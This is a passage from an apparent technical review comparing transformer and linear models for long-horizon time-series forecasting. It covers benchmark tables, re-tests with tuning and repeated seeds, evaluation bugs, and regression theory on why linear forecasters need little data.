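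The table below gives the MSE at H = 96 for seven of the datasets. The last column shows how much PatchTST at L = 336 reduces the error relative to the better of the two linear models, which use the same window.

| Dataset | Channels | PatchTST, L = 512 | PatchTST, L = 336 | DLinear | NLinear | Lead at L = 336 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 862 | 0.360 | 0.367 | 0.410 | 0.410 | 10.5% |
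| Electricity | 321 | 0.129 | 0.130 | 0.140 | 0.141 | 7.1% |
| Weather | 21 | 0.149 | 0.152 | 0.176 | 0.182 | 13.6% |
| ETTh1 | 7 | 0.370 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.374 | −0.3% |
| ETTh2 | 7 | 0.274 | 0.274 | 0.289 | 0.277 | 1.1% |
| ETTm1 | 7 | 0.293 | 0.290 | 0.299 | 0.306 | 3.0% |
| ETTm2 | 7 | 0.166 | 0.165 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 1.2% |

Including ILI, the smaller version of PatchTST beats DLinear in 30 of 32 combinations of dataset and horizon, ties in one and loses in one. Nie's group left out Exchange-Rate, where the linear models had one of their largest margins in 2022.

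DLinear is sometimes a weak baseline, though. PatchTST's average error over the four ETTh2 horizons is 23% below DLinear's, but its error is only 1% below NLinear's at 96 hours and 4% below at 720. PatchTST and NLinear both adjust for ETTh2's shift in level and DLinear does not, so most of the 23% probably does not come from attention.

If transformers lose because they have too little data, PatchTST's lead should grow with the number of channels, since each channel supplies more training windows. The table gives this some support, with a lead of 7% to 14% on the three datasets with more than seven channels and at most 3% on the ETT sets. But the lead is bigger on Weather, which has 21 channels, than on Traffic, which has 862. ILI has the shortest record, yet PatchTST leads NLinear there by about 10% at 24 weeks (1.522 against 1.683). The lead also varies with the horizon: at 720 steps, PatchTST's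 lead over DLinear falls below 1% on Electricity and Weather and remains substantial only on Traffic, at 7%. Having many channels may help, but the datasets also differ in sampling interval and predictability, and eight datasets are too few to separate the causes.

### iTransformer and a comparison with equal windows

iTransformer (2024), with its one token per channel, depends on channels in a more direct way. A learned linear layer produces the tokens, so every time step has its own fixed weights and Zeng's objection about lost order does not apply. Attention between the tokens lets a forecast for one road sensor draw on a sensor upstream, for example. A feed-forward network processes each channel's vector, and a final linear layer produces its H forecasts.

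Ait Yahia and colleagues found only one published comparison that gave strong transformers and very small linear models the same 720-step window. It is in Niu and colleagues' paper on PhaseFormer, a small attention model. The comparison's three linear models, TimeBase, SparseTSF and FITS, restrict the weight matrix so heavily that TimeBase needs only 396 weights to forecast 720 steps and SparseTSF needs only 925. The errors are averages over the four horizons.

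| Dataset | PatchTST | iTransformer | TimeBase | SparseTSF | FITS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.394 | 0.406 | 0.418 | 0.413 | 0.410 |
| Electricity | 0.169 | 0.165 | 0.167 | 0.168 | 0.172 |
| Weather | 0.223 | 0.233 | 0.227 | 0.243 | 0.241 |
| ETTh1 | 0.420 | 0.453 | 0.404 | 0.406 | 0.419 |
| ETTh2 | 0.344 | 0.392 | 0.347 | 0.345 | 0.334 |
| ETTm1 | 0.354 | 0.370 | 0.356 | 0.362 | 0.359 |
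| ETTm2 | 0.251 | 0.278 | 0.250 | 0.252 | 0.285 |

iTransformer beats all three linear models on Traffic and Electricity, which have hundreds of channels, and loses to all three on ETTh1, ETTh2 and ETTm1, which have seven. On ETTh1 its error is 12% above TimeBase's. That is the pattern one would expect if attention between channels pays off only when there are many of them, or when there is enough data to learn how they are related. PatchTST is close to the best linear model everywhere except on Traffic, where it leads by 4%, and ETTh1, where it trails by 4%.

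Niu's group ran all the baselines themselves, using the official code. They had a reason to favour PhaseFormer, but none to favour either PatchTST or TimeBase over the other. A fixed 720-step window may still suit some models better than others, and iTransformer's result on ETTh1 depends a good deal on the set-up.

### The Hugging Face reply

Hugging Face, which maintains a widely used library of transformer models, responded to Zeng's paper in 2023 with a blog post arguing that transformers are effective for forecasting. The post's Chinese edition, *Transformer 模型能够有效地进行时间序列预测 (使用 Autoformer)*, compares a channel-independent version of Autoformer with DLinear on three datasets. It uses the mean absolute scaled error, which divides a model's average error by that of a naive forecast on the training data. Autoformer had the lower error on all three datasets, with 0.910 against DLinear's 0.965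 on Traffic, 0.751 against 0.831 on Electricity, and 1.087 against 1.690 on Exchange-Rate.

On Traffic, Autoformer and DLinear both forecast 24 hours from a 48-hour window. The linear models had 336 hours in 2022, and 48 is too few for DLinear to tell weekdays from weekends. Autoformer received the date and time as inputs, and the data-loading code also gave it lagged values from before the window. Hugging Face concedes that a linear model with a long enough window could recognise weekends too. The test included only seven forecasts for each sensor. The post shows that a transformer with calendar information can beat a linear model without it over a short window, which does not contradict the 2022 results.

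In a second table in the post, a plain transformer scored 0.876 on Traffic when it handled channels separately and 1.046 when it handled them jointly. Informer scored 0.924 and 1.131, respectively. Both joint versions lost to DLinear and both separate versions beat it, which agrees with Nie's results. Hugging Face concludes that joint models need more data than the small public datasets provide. That is plausible, but the post does not test it by varying the amount of data.

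### Re-tests with tuning and repeated runs

The broadest re-test is *Position* (Brigato, Morand and colleagues, 2025), a preprint later published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* as *There are no Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2026). It compared DLinear, PatchTST, iTransformer, the newer transformer TimeXer, and TimeMixer, which uses feed-forward networks instead of attention. The 14 datasets included seven of the usual nine, plus others on air quality, rainfall, pedestrian counts and brain activity.

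Each model got the same tuning budget of 40 trials in an automatic search over window length (96 to 512), learning rate, width and number of layers. Brigato and colleagues chose the settings with the lowest validation error and then trained the final model with three random seeds, for more than 3,500 networks in all. The table shows the MSE on some of the datasets, averaged over seeds and horizons.

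| Dataset | DLinear | PatchTST | iTransformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.474 | 0.414 | 0.424 |
| ETTh2 | 0.485 | 0.379 | 0.378 |
| Electricity | 0.162 | 0.164 | 0.166 |
| Weather | 0.244 | 0.225 | 0.239 |
| KDDCup2018 | 0.997 | 1.086 | 1.088 |
| MotorImagery | 4.592 | 3.775 | 1.692 |

When the five models are ranked by MSE on each dataset, DLinear's average rank is 3.21 and the others' are between 2.93 and 3.00, where 3 is the midpoint. DLinear beat PatchTST on six datasets and lost on eight, and it had the same record against iTransformer. A Friedman test, which checks whether average ranks differ by more than chance would explain, gave p = 0.95. This test also included iPatch, a combination of PatchTST and iTransformer that Brigato's group built for the purpose.

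The title's claim that there are no champions is fair, but the test would usually have missed a model with a modest advantage. In the paper's pairwise comparisons, 11 wins out of 14 were only just significant, and a model that truly did better on two-thirds of datasets would reach 11 wins only about a quarter of the time. Ranks also ignore the size of the differences between models, some of which are large.

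Contrary to the usual pattern, the transformer PatchTST leads the linear model DLinear by 13% on ETTh1 and 22% on ETTh2, the smallest benchmarks. DLinear is slightly ahead on Electricity, which has 321 channels. But DLinear's error on ETTh1 looks too high. The settings that Zeng's group used gave an average of 0.423, so a 40-trial search produced a linear model 12% worse than the published one. Either the search chose poor settings or something else in the set-up differs. iTransformer is also well ahead of a linear model on ETTh1 here, although it was well behind the linear models on that dataset in Niu's comparison.

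*Unveiling the limitations of transformer models in time series forecasting* (2026), by researchers at the Norwegian research institute SINTEF and the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, compares transformers with the linear models of 2022 and repeats the training with different initial weights and different splits of the data. The transformers were generally less accurate, and their results varied significantly more from run to run. Changing the split is a harder test than changing only the initial weights, because it shows whether a ranking depends on which months fall in the test period.

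In a smaller study, *UrbanAI 2025 Challenge*, Gokhman extended the 2022 result to forecasting temperatures from other variables, without past temperatures as an input. Linear, NLinear and DLinear all beat a plain transformer, Informer and Autoformer, but the study did not include PatchTST or iTransformer. NLinear was the most accurate on the training, validation and test data. If the transformers had only overfitted, they should have done well on the training data. Their higher error there suggests that they failed to fit it, which would be a problem of training or design rather than too little data.

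### Set-up choices that can reverse a ranking

The look-back window has the largest measured effect. SparseTSF's average error on Traffic falls from 0.635 with a 96-hour window to 0.467 with 192 hours and 0.405 with 720, a total reduction of 36%. Most of the gain comes once the window covers a full week. With equal windows, SparseTSF and PatchTST differ by only 5% on this dataset. Ait Yahia and colleagues also averaged the published results of CycleNet-Linear, a linear model that stores a repeating cycle in its weights. Because it already stores the cycle, a longer window helps it less on Traffic, where its error falls from 0.486 to 0.406. On ETTh1 it does best at 336 hours (0.416) and is hardly better at 720 (0.430) than at 96 (0.433).

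The length of the input window alone can change which model ranks higher. In Nie's case study, DLinear has an error of 0.410 on Traffic with 336 hours of history. The channel-independent transformer without patches does worse than this with 96 hours (0.518) but better with the same 336 hours (0.397). One popular benchmark library sets every window to 96 steps by default, which puts linear models at a disadvantage even though all models get the same amount of history.

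Many papers copy their baseline scores from earlier ones instead of rerunning the models. Nie's group took DLinear's results from Zeng's paper, at L = 336 only, but ran FEDformer, Autoformer and Informer with six window lengths and reported the best. They also copied an apparent misprint, a score of 1.420 for Pyraformer on ILI, which would make that model more accurate there than the smaller PatchTST. Rerunning the models can also change the scores. On Weather at H = 96, the best of the six FEDformer runs had an error of 0.238, 10% higher than the 0.217 in Zeng's table. Many of the improvements reported for new models are no larger than this difference.

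Tuning can matter just as much. Brigato and colleagues traced DLinear's error on Weather at H = 96 through several papers. It was 0.195 to 0.198 when all models shared the same settings, 0.176 when researchers tuned it, and 0.168 in Brigato and colleagues' own search, an improvement of 15%. Much of this probably comes from the window, which was among the tuned settings. In the benchmark library mentioned above, iTransformer has a lower average error than PatchTST with shared settings (0.342 against 0.373) but a higher one after tuning (0.317 against 0.305).

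Even among sensible settings, picking the best one noticeably lowers the reported error. *CombinationTS* (2026) tests a transformer encoder in many combinations with other components. On ETTh1 at H = 96, the average error is 0.393 and the lowest is 0.379, a gap of 4%. A paper that reports the best of many variants of its own model but only one version of each competing model can show a lead of that size even if its model is no better.

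Relying on a single run is risky for the same reason, especially with complex models. The main tables in Nie's paper come from one random seed. In Brigato's experiments, using the best of three seeds instead of their average reduces error on ETTh1 by 1.6% for PatchTST and 0.3% for DLinear. That 1.6% is about as large as PatchTST's leads on ETTh2 and ETTm2. Occasionally a run fails badly. PatchTST's error averaged 0.864 on a Beijing air-quality dataset, compared with 0.576 for its best runs, and TimeMixer's averaged 33,705 on Exchange-Rate, compared with 1.40 for its best runs. DLinear's best and average scores were within 3% of each other on every dataset.

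*Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026) trained forecasting models, including iTransformer, with 100 seeds each on Traffic and Weather. Models with fewer parameters had a clearly narrower range of errors and a smaller standard deviation. The larger models had fewer unusually bad runs relative to their own spread, so their problem was general variability more than rare failures. These findings don't explain why transformers would have higher average error, but they mean that a single run is weaker evidence about a transformer than about a linear model.

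A programming error has also distorted some published results. The code released with Informer processed test windows in batches and discarded the last batch if it was incomplete. Many later projects inherited this error, so models evaluated with different batch sizes were scored on slightly different sets of windows. *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines* (2024) counts 2,785 test windows in ETTh1. With batches of 32, the code drops one window. With batches of 128 it drops 97, or 3.5% of the test set, and with batches of 512 it drops 225, or 8%. On Weather, which has 10,444 test windows, batches of 128 lose only 0.7%. The dropped windows are always the latest, which may be the hardest to forecast if the series has drifted.

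Ait Yahia and colleagues checked the official code of 16 models in September 2026 and found that five still lost test windows this way, not counting one that predates the discovery of the error. One of the five, xPatch, deliberately keeps the faulty setting so that its scores match older published ones, and reports corrected results separately.

The effect of the missing windows on reported accuracy is harder to measure. SparseTSF's average error on ETTh1 with a 720-hour window is 0.394 in its own paper's uncorrected results and 0.406 in Niu's comparison, whose code keeps all the windows. But its figures for Electricity also differ by about 3% (0.163 and 0.168), and few windows should be missing there, so other settings must account for part of the difference. The missing windows add a discrepancy of perhaps a few percent to comparisons across papers, which is enough to reorder the leading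 models on ETTh1, but they do not inherently favour transformers or linear models.

### Criticism of the benchmark itself

Even a careful comparison depends on which datasets and horizons are averaged. In Brigato's experiments, the average MSE over all 14 datasets is 0.57 for iTransformer and 0.80 for DLinear. Almost all of iTransformer's lead comes from MotorImagery, where errors are several times larger than elsewhere. Without that dataset, the averages are 0.48 and 0.51. The original iTransformer paper counted the four ETT datasets as one, which raised the model's share of wins from 33% to 71%.

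Brigato and colleagues also left out one forecast horizon at a time on six datasets. TimeXer came first when they removed the 96-step or 192-step horizon, iTransformer when they removed the 720-step horizon, and DLinear when they removed the 336-step horizon. DLinear's first place is probably an accident. The four averages imply that its mean error was about 0.68 at 336 steps and 0.47 at 720, although forecasting further ahead should be harder. One or two anomalous results at 336 steps would be enough to explain why DLinear moved from last place to first when that horizon was removed.

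Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto (2026), in *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?*, object to the standard benchmark procedure. They trace it to Informer, which established the fixed horizons, the small group of datasets and the ranking by average MSE and mean absolute error. In their view, researchers now design models to lower these error scores, and a reduction of 0.003 may reflect familiarity with the datasets more than a better understanding of how series evolve. They propose also measuring whether forecasts preserve trends and seasonal patterns and whether they help with actual decisions. They also recommend examining errors window by window, since a model that does well in ordinary weeks can have a low average error even if it does badly after a sudden change.

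Their concern about specialisation is well founded, given how many models researchers have compared on the same test periods. Their argument that MSE penalises a model for smoothing over outliers is weaker, because squared error is lowest on average when the forecast is the mean of the possible outcomes. If nobody could have predicted an outlier, smoothing over it is the right choice under MSE too. They also do not test whether their proposed measures would change the ranking of transformers and linear models.

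The models are also hard to rank because they perform similarly on most of the datasets. Brigato and colleagues saw substantial differences on only two of their 14, MotorImagery and BenzeneConcentration, neither of which belongs to the usual nine. They also checked the common advice to use transformers on data with clear patterns and linear models on data without them. PatchTST beat DLinear on an example of each, though two datasets are too few to refute the advice. If attention between channels exploited their similarity, iTransformer would be expected to gain on PatchTST as the channels became more alike, but it did not.

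## Why linear forecasters need little data

Linear forecasters have similar accuracy to transformers on most of these benchmarks, although they can represent far fewer patterns. Regression theory explains much of this similarity. A weighted sum of past values can capture the patterns that dominate electricity, traffic and weather records, and a textbook formula gives roughly how many examples are needed to estimate the weights.

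### What a weighted sum can forecast

If every day in an hourly record repeats the one before, a linear model can forecast it with a single weight, y(t) = y(t − 24), whatever the shape of the daily pattern. A straight-line trend takes two weights, y(t) = 2y(t − 1) − y(t − 2), which is the last value plus the last change. A series with both a daily cycle and a straight-line trend also takes two, y(t) = 2y(t − 24) − y(t − 48), so the forecast for 3 p.m. tomorrow is today's 3 p.m. value plus the change from yesterday's.

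A weighted sum can also forecast an autoregression, a series in which each value is a fraction φ of the previous one plus a random shock. The best forecast h steps ahead is φʰ times the latest value. With φ = 0.9, the weight is 0.9 for the next step, 0.35 for the tenth and practically zero for the ninety-sixth. A direct forecaster can represent these different weights because it has a separate row of weights for every future step.

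A linear forecaster takes the height of the daily peak and the slope of the trend from the input window instead of storing them in its weights. Weights fitted to one customer's electricity use can therefore also work for a customer who uses ten times as much.

In *Characteristic Root Analysis and Regularization for Linear Time Series Forecasting*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a noise-free series that obeys a linear recurrence as a sum of terms of the form C·rᵗ, where the numbers r are called characteristic roots. A root of 1 produces a constant level, a repeated root of 1 produces a trend, a root between 0 and 1 produces a decay, and a pair of complex roots produces an oscillation. They state that a linear model can forecast any such series whose roots are among the model's own, even if the series was not in its training data.

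Real series contain noise, and rules with few weights handle it badly. The two-weight rule for a cycle with a trend multiplies the variance of the noise in its inputs by five (2² + 1²). Spreading the weights over many past days averages out the noise, which is why linear forecasters benefit from windows of 336 or 720 steps even though two weights are enough for a clean signal. But each extra weight has to be estimated from the same noisy data.

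### One regression under several names

Since 2022, researchers have published many variants of the linear forecaster. *An Analysis of Linear Time Series Forecasting Models* (Toner and Darlow, 2024) proves that several popular ones are almost the same model.

DLinear is the simplest case. Its moving average t equals Dx for some fixed matrix D, so its forecast, W₁t + W₂(x − t), becomes

ŷ = W₁Dx + W₂(x − Dx) = (W₁D + W₂ − W₂D)x

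which is a single matrix times x. Conversely, DLinear can reproduce any matrix A by setting W₁ = W₂ = A, because At + A(x − t) = Ax. The two models can therefore make exactly the same forecasts, and splitting off the trend adds parameters but no new abilities.

NLinear forecasts changes from the last value x_L, which fixes the weight on x_L so that each row of weights sums to one. If the whole window rises by 10 units, so does the forecast. RLinear, a 2023 model that combines one linear layer with instance normalisation, has the same constraint, and its constant term scales with the window's standard deviation σ.

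FITS applies three linear steps, although it looks the least like the other linear models. It converts the window into frequencies with a Fourier transform, multiplies them by a matrix of complex numbers, and transforms the result back. Toner and Darlow show that FITS can represent every linear map if it keeps all the frequencies and the window is at least as long as the horizon.

| Model | Possible forecasts | Constraint on A |
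|---|---|---|
| Linear, DLinear, FITS | Ax + b | None |
| NLinear | Ax + b | Each row sums to one |
| RLinear, FITS with instance normalisation | Ax + σb | Each row sums to one |

These linear forecasters are all ordinary linear regressions on suitable features. NLinear predicts y − x_L from x − x_L, where x is the input window, x_L is its last value, and y is the future values. RLinear predicts y minus the window's mean from x minus that mean, with the window's standard deviation σ as an extra input.

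This matters for training because the squared error of a linear regression is a bowl-shaped function of the weights. It has one lowest point (as long as no input is an exact combination of the others), and a formula gives its location. If X holds one training window per row and Y the values that followed, the weights are

Ŵ = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY

Fitting a linear forecaster in closed form requires no learning rate or random starting point, and it cannot get stuck in a poor solution. Toner and Darlow trained four of the variants, all with normalisation, by gradient descent for 50 epochs (passes through the data) on ETTh1, with L = 720 and H = 336. They recovered each model's matrix by feeding in windows that were zero except for a single 1. The matrices looked nearly identical, and all of them moved towards the closed-form solution during training.

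They also compared the errors on eight datasets at four horizons. The closed-form solution was the most accurate in 23 of the 32 settings, or 72%. This apparently counts a win when either of its two versions, with or without instance normalisation, came first. Most of the winning margins were tiny. On Traffic at H = 96, all nine models scored between 0.385 and 0.387. These results are stronger evidence that the variants are interchangeable than that the closed form is superior.

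Linear models trained by gradient descent sometimes forecast better than the exact least-squares solution. On Exchange-Rate, they did so at every horizon. At 720 days, the exact solution had an error of 1.392, compared with 0.717 for the trained Linear model. On ETTh1 at 720 hours, FITS with instance normalisation had an error of 0.428, compared with 0.460 for the corresponding exact solution. The exact solution fits the training period as closely as a linear model can, which harms its forecasts when the record is short or the test period differs. Stopping gradient descent early results in a looser fit. The constant term in FITS also learns very slowly, which Toner and Darlow describe as an accidental safeguard.

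Normalisation makes much more difference than the choice of variant. On ETTh2 at 720 hours, it reduced the error of the exact solution from 0.900 to 0.380.

### The cost of estimating the weights

Even if the best possible forecast is a weighted sum, weights estimated from a finite record will be slightly wrong. For ordinary least squares, the expected increase in squared error is

excess error = σ² p / (n − p − 1)

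where σ² is now the variance of the noise that no model could predict, p the number of weights and n the number of independent examples. Mourtada (2019), in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*, gives this as the exact value when the inputs follow a normal distribution.

*Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (2026) gives a three-line proof. For given inputs, the errors in the weights have covariance σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹. The excess error on a new example is the trace (the sum of the diagonal) of the product of this matrix and the inputs' covariance Σ. On average, (XᵀX)⁻¹ equals Σ⁻¹/(n − p − 1), so Σ cancels, leaving a p × p identity matrix, whose trace is p. The average excess error is therefore σ²p/(n − p − 1).

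For a linear forecaster, p is the window length, not the size of the whole matrix, because least squares fits each row separately. The map from 336 hours to 96 has 32,256 weights, but each row has only 336, and all the training windows are used to fit them. The table applies the formula to the two smallest kinds of benchmark, with H = 96 for ETTh1 and 24 for ILI.

| Dataset and window | Weights per row (p) | Examples (n) | Excess error, as a share of σ² |
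|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1, L = 336, one channel | 336 | 8,209 | 4.3% |
| ETTh1, L = 720, one channel | 720 | 7,825 | 10.1% |
| ETTh1, L = 720, seven channels sharing weights | 720 | 54,775 | 1.3% |
| ILI, L = 104, one channel | 104 | 549 | 23.4% |
| ILI, L = 104, seven channels sharing weights | 104 | 3,843 | 2.8% |

These increases in error are small compared with the differences of 27% to 45% between linear models and FEDformer on several datasets in 2022. Only the increase for ILI with a separate model for each channel comes close. No comparable formula exists for a transformer, and its parameter count is a poor substitute because gradient descent does not use all of a network's degrees of freedom. The calculation therefore shows that a year of hourly data can be enough for a linear forecaster, but not how much a transformer would need.

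An experiment by Wang and colleagues provides a rough check of the formula. They fitted linear models with a 720-hour window to ETTh1, using either one matrix for all seven channels or a separate matrix for each. At H = 96, the shared matrix scored 0.375 and the separate ones 0.397, which is 6% worse. The formula predicts a difference of about 9%. On ETTm1, which has four times as many rows, separate matrices did slightly better at this horizon (0.297 against 0.306), so fitting each channel individually helped more than having less data per matrix hurt.

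The formula is for independent examples, and sliding windows are not independent. Correlated errors are a bigger problem than overlapping inputs. When a correctly specified autoregression forecasts one step ahead, each error is a new random shock, so the errors are independent even though neighbouring windows share most of their values. But at 96 steps ahead, the error contains the shocks from all 96 steps, and the next window's error contains 95 of the same shocks. The fit therefore counts one unusual week many times, as if each window were separate evidence.

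With a single input, correlation multiplies the variance of the estimated weight by roughly

1 + 2 Σₖ ρₓ(k) ρₑ(k)

where ρₓ(k) and ρₑ(k) are the correlations of the input and of the error with themselves k steps apart. If these decay as 0.9ᵏ and 0.8ᵏ, the factor is about six, and a cost of 4.3% becomes 26%. Those rates are only illustrative, but they show that the figures for single channels are optimistic. The figures for shared weights are optimistic for a second reason, since the seven channels record related quantities at the same times.

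### Ridge regression

Mourtada also proves that without some assumption about the true weights, no estimator can guarantee an excess error below σ²p/(n − p + 1), whatever the distribution of the inputs. Least squares almost reaches this limit, so doing better on a small dataset requires assuming something about those weights.

Ridge regression assumes that the weights are not very large. It adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the training error. With X and Y as before, the solution is

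Ŵ = (XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹XᵀY

Ridge regression acts separately on each principal direction of the data, that is, each of the independent patterns that make up the windows' variation. With penalty λ, it multiplies the least-squares estimate along a direction by s/(s + λ), where s is the variance along that direction. The estimate therefore shrinks towards zero when s is small compared with λ and barely changes when s is large. *Decomposing Rank Reversals under Temporal Nonstationarity* (2026) uses the sum of the squares of these factors as the effective number of weights in the part of the error caused by noise.

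Time series suit this method because neighbouring values are so similar that a few smooth patterns account for most of the variation between windows. Suppose that 20 of 336 directions have a variance of 10 and the other 316 a variance of 0.01. With λ = 0.1, the 20 strong directions count as 19.6 weights and the 316 weak ones together count as 2.6. Noise then adds about as much error as it would in a regression with 22 weights. But the model also loses most of whatever predictive information the weak directions contained.

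Wang and colleagues reach a similar result by limiting the rank of the matrix, which forces all the forecasts to depend on a small number of patterns in the window. On six datasets with a 720-step window, their two regularised linear methods had the lowest error in 22 of 24 settings, and PatchTST had the lowest in the other two. The comparison favours the linear methods, because Wang and colleagues chose one method's penalty by its test error and reported the best of three candidates' test results for the other. This selection could have changed some of the winners, since margins are as small as 0.268 against 0.274 (ETTh2 at H = 96). The leads are larger on ETTh1, for example 0.425 against 0.456 at H = 720.

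### Fewer weights through known cycles

A much stronger restriction is possible when a series is known to have a daily cycle. SparseTSF arranges a 720-hour window as a grid of 30 days by 24 hours. To forecast 3 p.m. on a future day, it takes a weighted sum of the 3 p.m. values from the past 30 days. It uses the same 30 weights for all 24 hours of that day. Mapping 30 past days to 30 future days therefore takes 30 × 30 = 900 weights, compared with 720 × 720 = 518,400 for the full matrix. A preliminary smoothing step adds 25 weights, for a total of 925.

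Each row now has 30 weights to estimate instead of 720, and every window contains 24 examples for estimating them, one per hour of the day. Even if each window is counted as only one example, the formula's estimate of the error added by fitting the weights falls from 10.1% to 0.4% for a single ETTh1 channel at H = 96.

TimeBase compresses the grid further, reducing the 30 past days to six numbers for each hour of the day and expanding those into 30 future days. The two steps take 396 parameters, including constants.

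FITS saves parameters by discarding high frequencies, on the assumption that they are mostly noise. In a 720-hour window, the daily cycle repeats 30 times, so it appears at frequency 30, with finer details of its shape at 60, 90 and so on. With its default settings for this window, FITS keeps the lowest 72 of 361 frequencies and needs 21,024 parameters to forecast 720 hours. Eefsen and colleagues found that FITS works well on periodic signals but has trouble with trends, irregular series and cycles too long to fit into the sequence it produces. When a cycle is too long, the transform spreads it over many frequencies, and the model learns spurious fast cycles.

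Published parameter counts for these models are unreliable. Ait Yahia and colleagues counted parameters from the official code and found that papers had reported between 462 and 133,600 for FITS on Electricity. Different forecast horizons cannot explain this 289-fold range. Even at the highest plausible counts, the folding and frequency models are at least 75 times smaller than the transformers in the same comparison.

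### Testing the restrictions in closed form

Differences in accuracy between these small models reflect both the restriction and how the models were trained. To separate the two effects, Ait Yahia and colleagues fitted each type of map exactly, using ridge regression with the penalty chosen on the validation data. All the maps used a 720-step window and subtracted its mean. The table compares the full matrix with the folded map, which shares weights as SparseTSF does but has no smoothing step. The naive forecast repeats the last day, or the last value for Exchange-Rate.

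| Dataset | Naive, H = 96 | Folded, H = 96 | Full, H = 96 | Naive, H = 720 | Folded, H = 720 | Full, H = 720 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.512 | 0.371 | 0.373 | 0.655 | 0.426 | 0.434 |
| ETTh2 | 0.391 | 0.293 | 0.271 | 0.525 | 0.383 | 0.384 |
| ETTm1 | 0.423 | 0.333 | 0.307 | 0.574 | 0.419 | 0.415 |
| ETTm2 | 0.263 | 0.198 | 0.162 | 0.471 | 0.362 | 0.351 |
| Electricity | 0.321 | 0.140 | 0.133 | 0.367 | 0.206 | 0.203 |
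| Traffic | 1.217 | 0.393 | 0.385 | 1.185 | 0.451 | 0.449 |
| Weather | 0.317 | 0.214 | 0.168 | 0.443 | 0.348 | 0.320 |
| Exchange-Rate | 0.081 | 0.105 | 0.084 | 0.810 | 0.968 | 0.916 |

A model with 900 weights does about as well as a full matrix of 518,400 on the four hourly datasets at H = 720. It does slightly better on ETTh1, as expected, because the record is short and the full matrix fits some noise. The improvement is only 2%, so a ridge penalty had probably already removed most of the full matrix's estimation error.

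Folding makes forecasts worse at H = 96 on the datasets with finer sampling, by 8% on ETTm1, 22% on ETTm2 and 27% on Weather, probably because a folded map ignores the latest readings. On the ETTm sets it used a period of half a day, so its forecast for the next quarter of an hour uses values from 12, 24 and 36 hours earlier but not the one from 15 minutes earlier. With shorter periods, the folded map was as accurate as the full matrix. SparseTSF itself uses a period of four steps on these datasets.

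Ait Yahia and colleagues tested frequency limits in the same way. On ETTh1 at H = 720, the error was 0.71 when the map used only the lowest 16 frequencies, which exclude the daily cycle. It fell to 0.51 with 32 frequencies, 0.45 with 64 and 0.432 with 128, which matched the full matrix. On Electricity and Traffic, the error with 128 frequencies was still 4% to 13% higher than with the full matrix, because their daily profiles have sharper peaks.

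Exchange-Rate has no cycle for the restrictions to exploit. Folding it at an arbitrary 24 days raised the error by 25% at H = 96. No fitted map beat repeating the last value at either horizon. When the researchers allowed stronger ridge penalties, these gave lower validation error, but the test error of the full matrix at 720 days rose from 0.916 to 1.10. The validation period was evidently a poor guide to the test period. Some trained linear models have beaten the last value at this horizon, including DLinear in 2022, but luck may have played a part, since the trained Linear model's average error of 0.717 in Toner and Darlow's experiments had a standard deviation of 0.170.

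### How far tuning can take a linear model

The closed-form fits in *An Analysis of Linear Time Series Forecasting Models* had no penalty and no tuning. In *How Good Can Linear Models Be for Time-Series Forecasting?*, Huang, Xu and Darlow (2026) studied how much careful tuning adds. They kept ridge regression as the model and searched over window length, normalisation, penalty strength and ways of augmenting the training data. The tuned models beat earlier linear forecasters in most combinations of dataset and horizon, and beat transformers, convolutional networks and multilayer perceptrons (plain feed-forward networks) on six of eight benchmarks.

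The best window length varied widely between series. On ETTm2, it grew with the forecast horizon H, roughly as H^0.46, but on Traffic and Exchange-Rate it shrank slightly as H increased, with an exponent of −0.19. Normalising by only the most recent part of the window was almost always better than using all of it. Series within one dataset often needed different settings, and the best arrangement ranged from one set of weights for all series to a separate set for each.

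That last finding may explain why linear models scored so differently on Weather in different tests. PatchTST's lead over the linear models of 2022 was largest there, at 0.152 against 0.176 for H = 96. But all nine linear models in Toner and Darlow's table scored between 0.141 and 0.145, and Huang and colleagues list 0.141, so PatchTST's advantage at this horizon came from a weak linear baseline. A longer window can't be the whole reason for the better linear scores, because the full matrix in the closed-form tests had 720 steps and still scored 0.168. A plausible cause is that the better results used separate weights for each of Weather's 21 quantities, since humidity and air pressure are unlikely to follow the same rule.

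PatchTST, a transformer, still has a lower error than tuned ridge regression on Traffic. It scored 0.360 to 0.367 at H = 96, while the listed error for ridge regression is 0.379, apparently at the same horizon. Ridge regression's six wins out of eight would also be stronger evidence if the neural networks had been tuned as thoroughly.

Some recent models with "linear" in their names do not belong in this comparison. vLinear (Yue, Guo and colleagues, 2026) mixes channels with fixed learned weights instead of attention, but it also contains two-layer perceptrons and normalises its internal values, so its forecast is not a weighted sum of the window. Its reported average error on ETTh1 is 0.416, against 0.424 for the same group's earlier OLinear, 0.454 for iTransformer, 0.456 for DLinear and 0.469 for PatchTST. This suggests that forecasting can work well without attention, but does not show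 that the data are linear.

### Where linear forecasters fail

Fixed weights cause errors when a series changes its behaviour. For example, a rule might forecast demand at 3 p.m. tomorrow as the average of the past fourteen 3 p.m. values. If a factory opens and demand jumps by 14 megawatts, the forecast rises by only one megawatt a day and takes two weeks to catch up. The weights in this rule already sum to one, but that constraint handles only a shift that affects the whole window, not one that occurs inside it. Huang's finding that recent values make the best reference level suggests that shifts inside the window are common in the benchmarks.

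A model that put all its weight on the latest day would adapt to a jump at once, but its forecasts would also carry that day's noise. A linear model uses the same weights for every window, so those weights have to be a compromise between adapting quickly and averaging out noise. A non-linear model could average past values in quiet periods and switch to recent ones after a jump.

A linear model can fail completely when a series switches between regimes that follow different rules. Suppose a series spends half its time in a regime where each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus noise, and half in a regime where the factor is −0.9. If the variance is the same in both, the best single weight on the previous value is zero, and the one-step linear forecast explains none of the variance. A model that recognised the regime could explain 81% of it. *CATS-Linear* (Jibao, Fu and colleagues, 2025)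 adds a classification step to a linear forecaster, based on the hypothesis that different windows follow different linear maps.

Gradual change limits the value of extra data. *Decomposing Rank Reversals under Temporal Nonstationarity* derives the best length of training history for ridge regression when the true weights drift at a steady rate. Under simplifying assumptions, it is approximately

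h ≈ (2V / Q)^(1/3)

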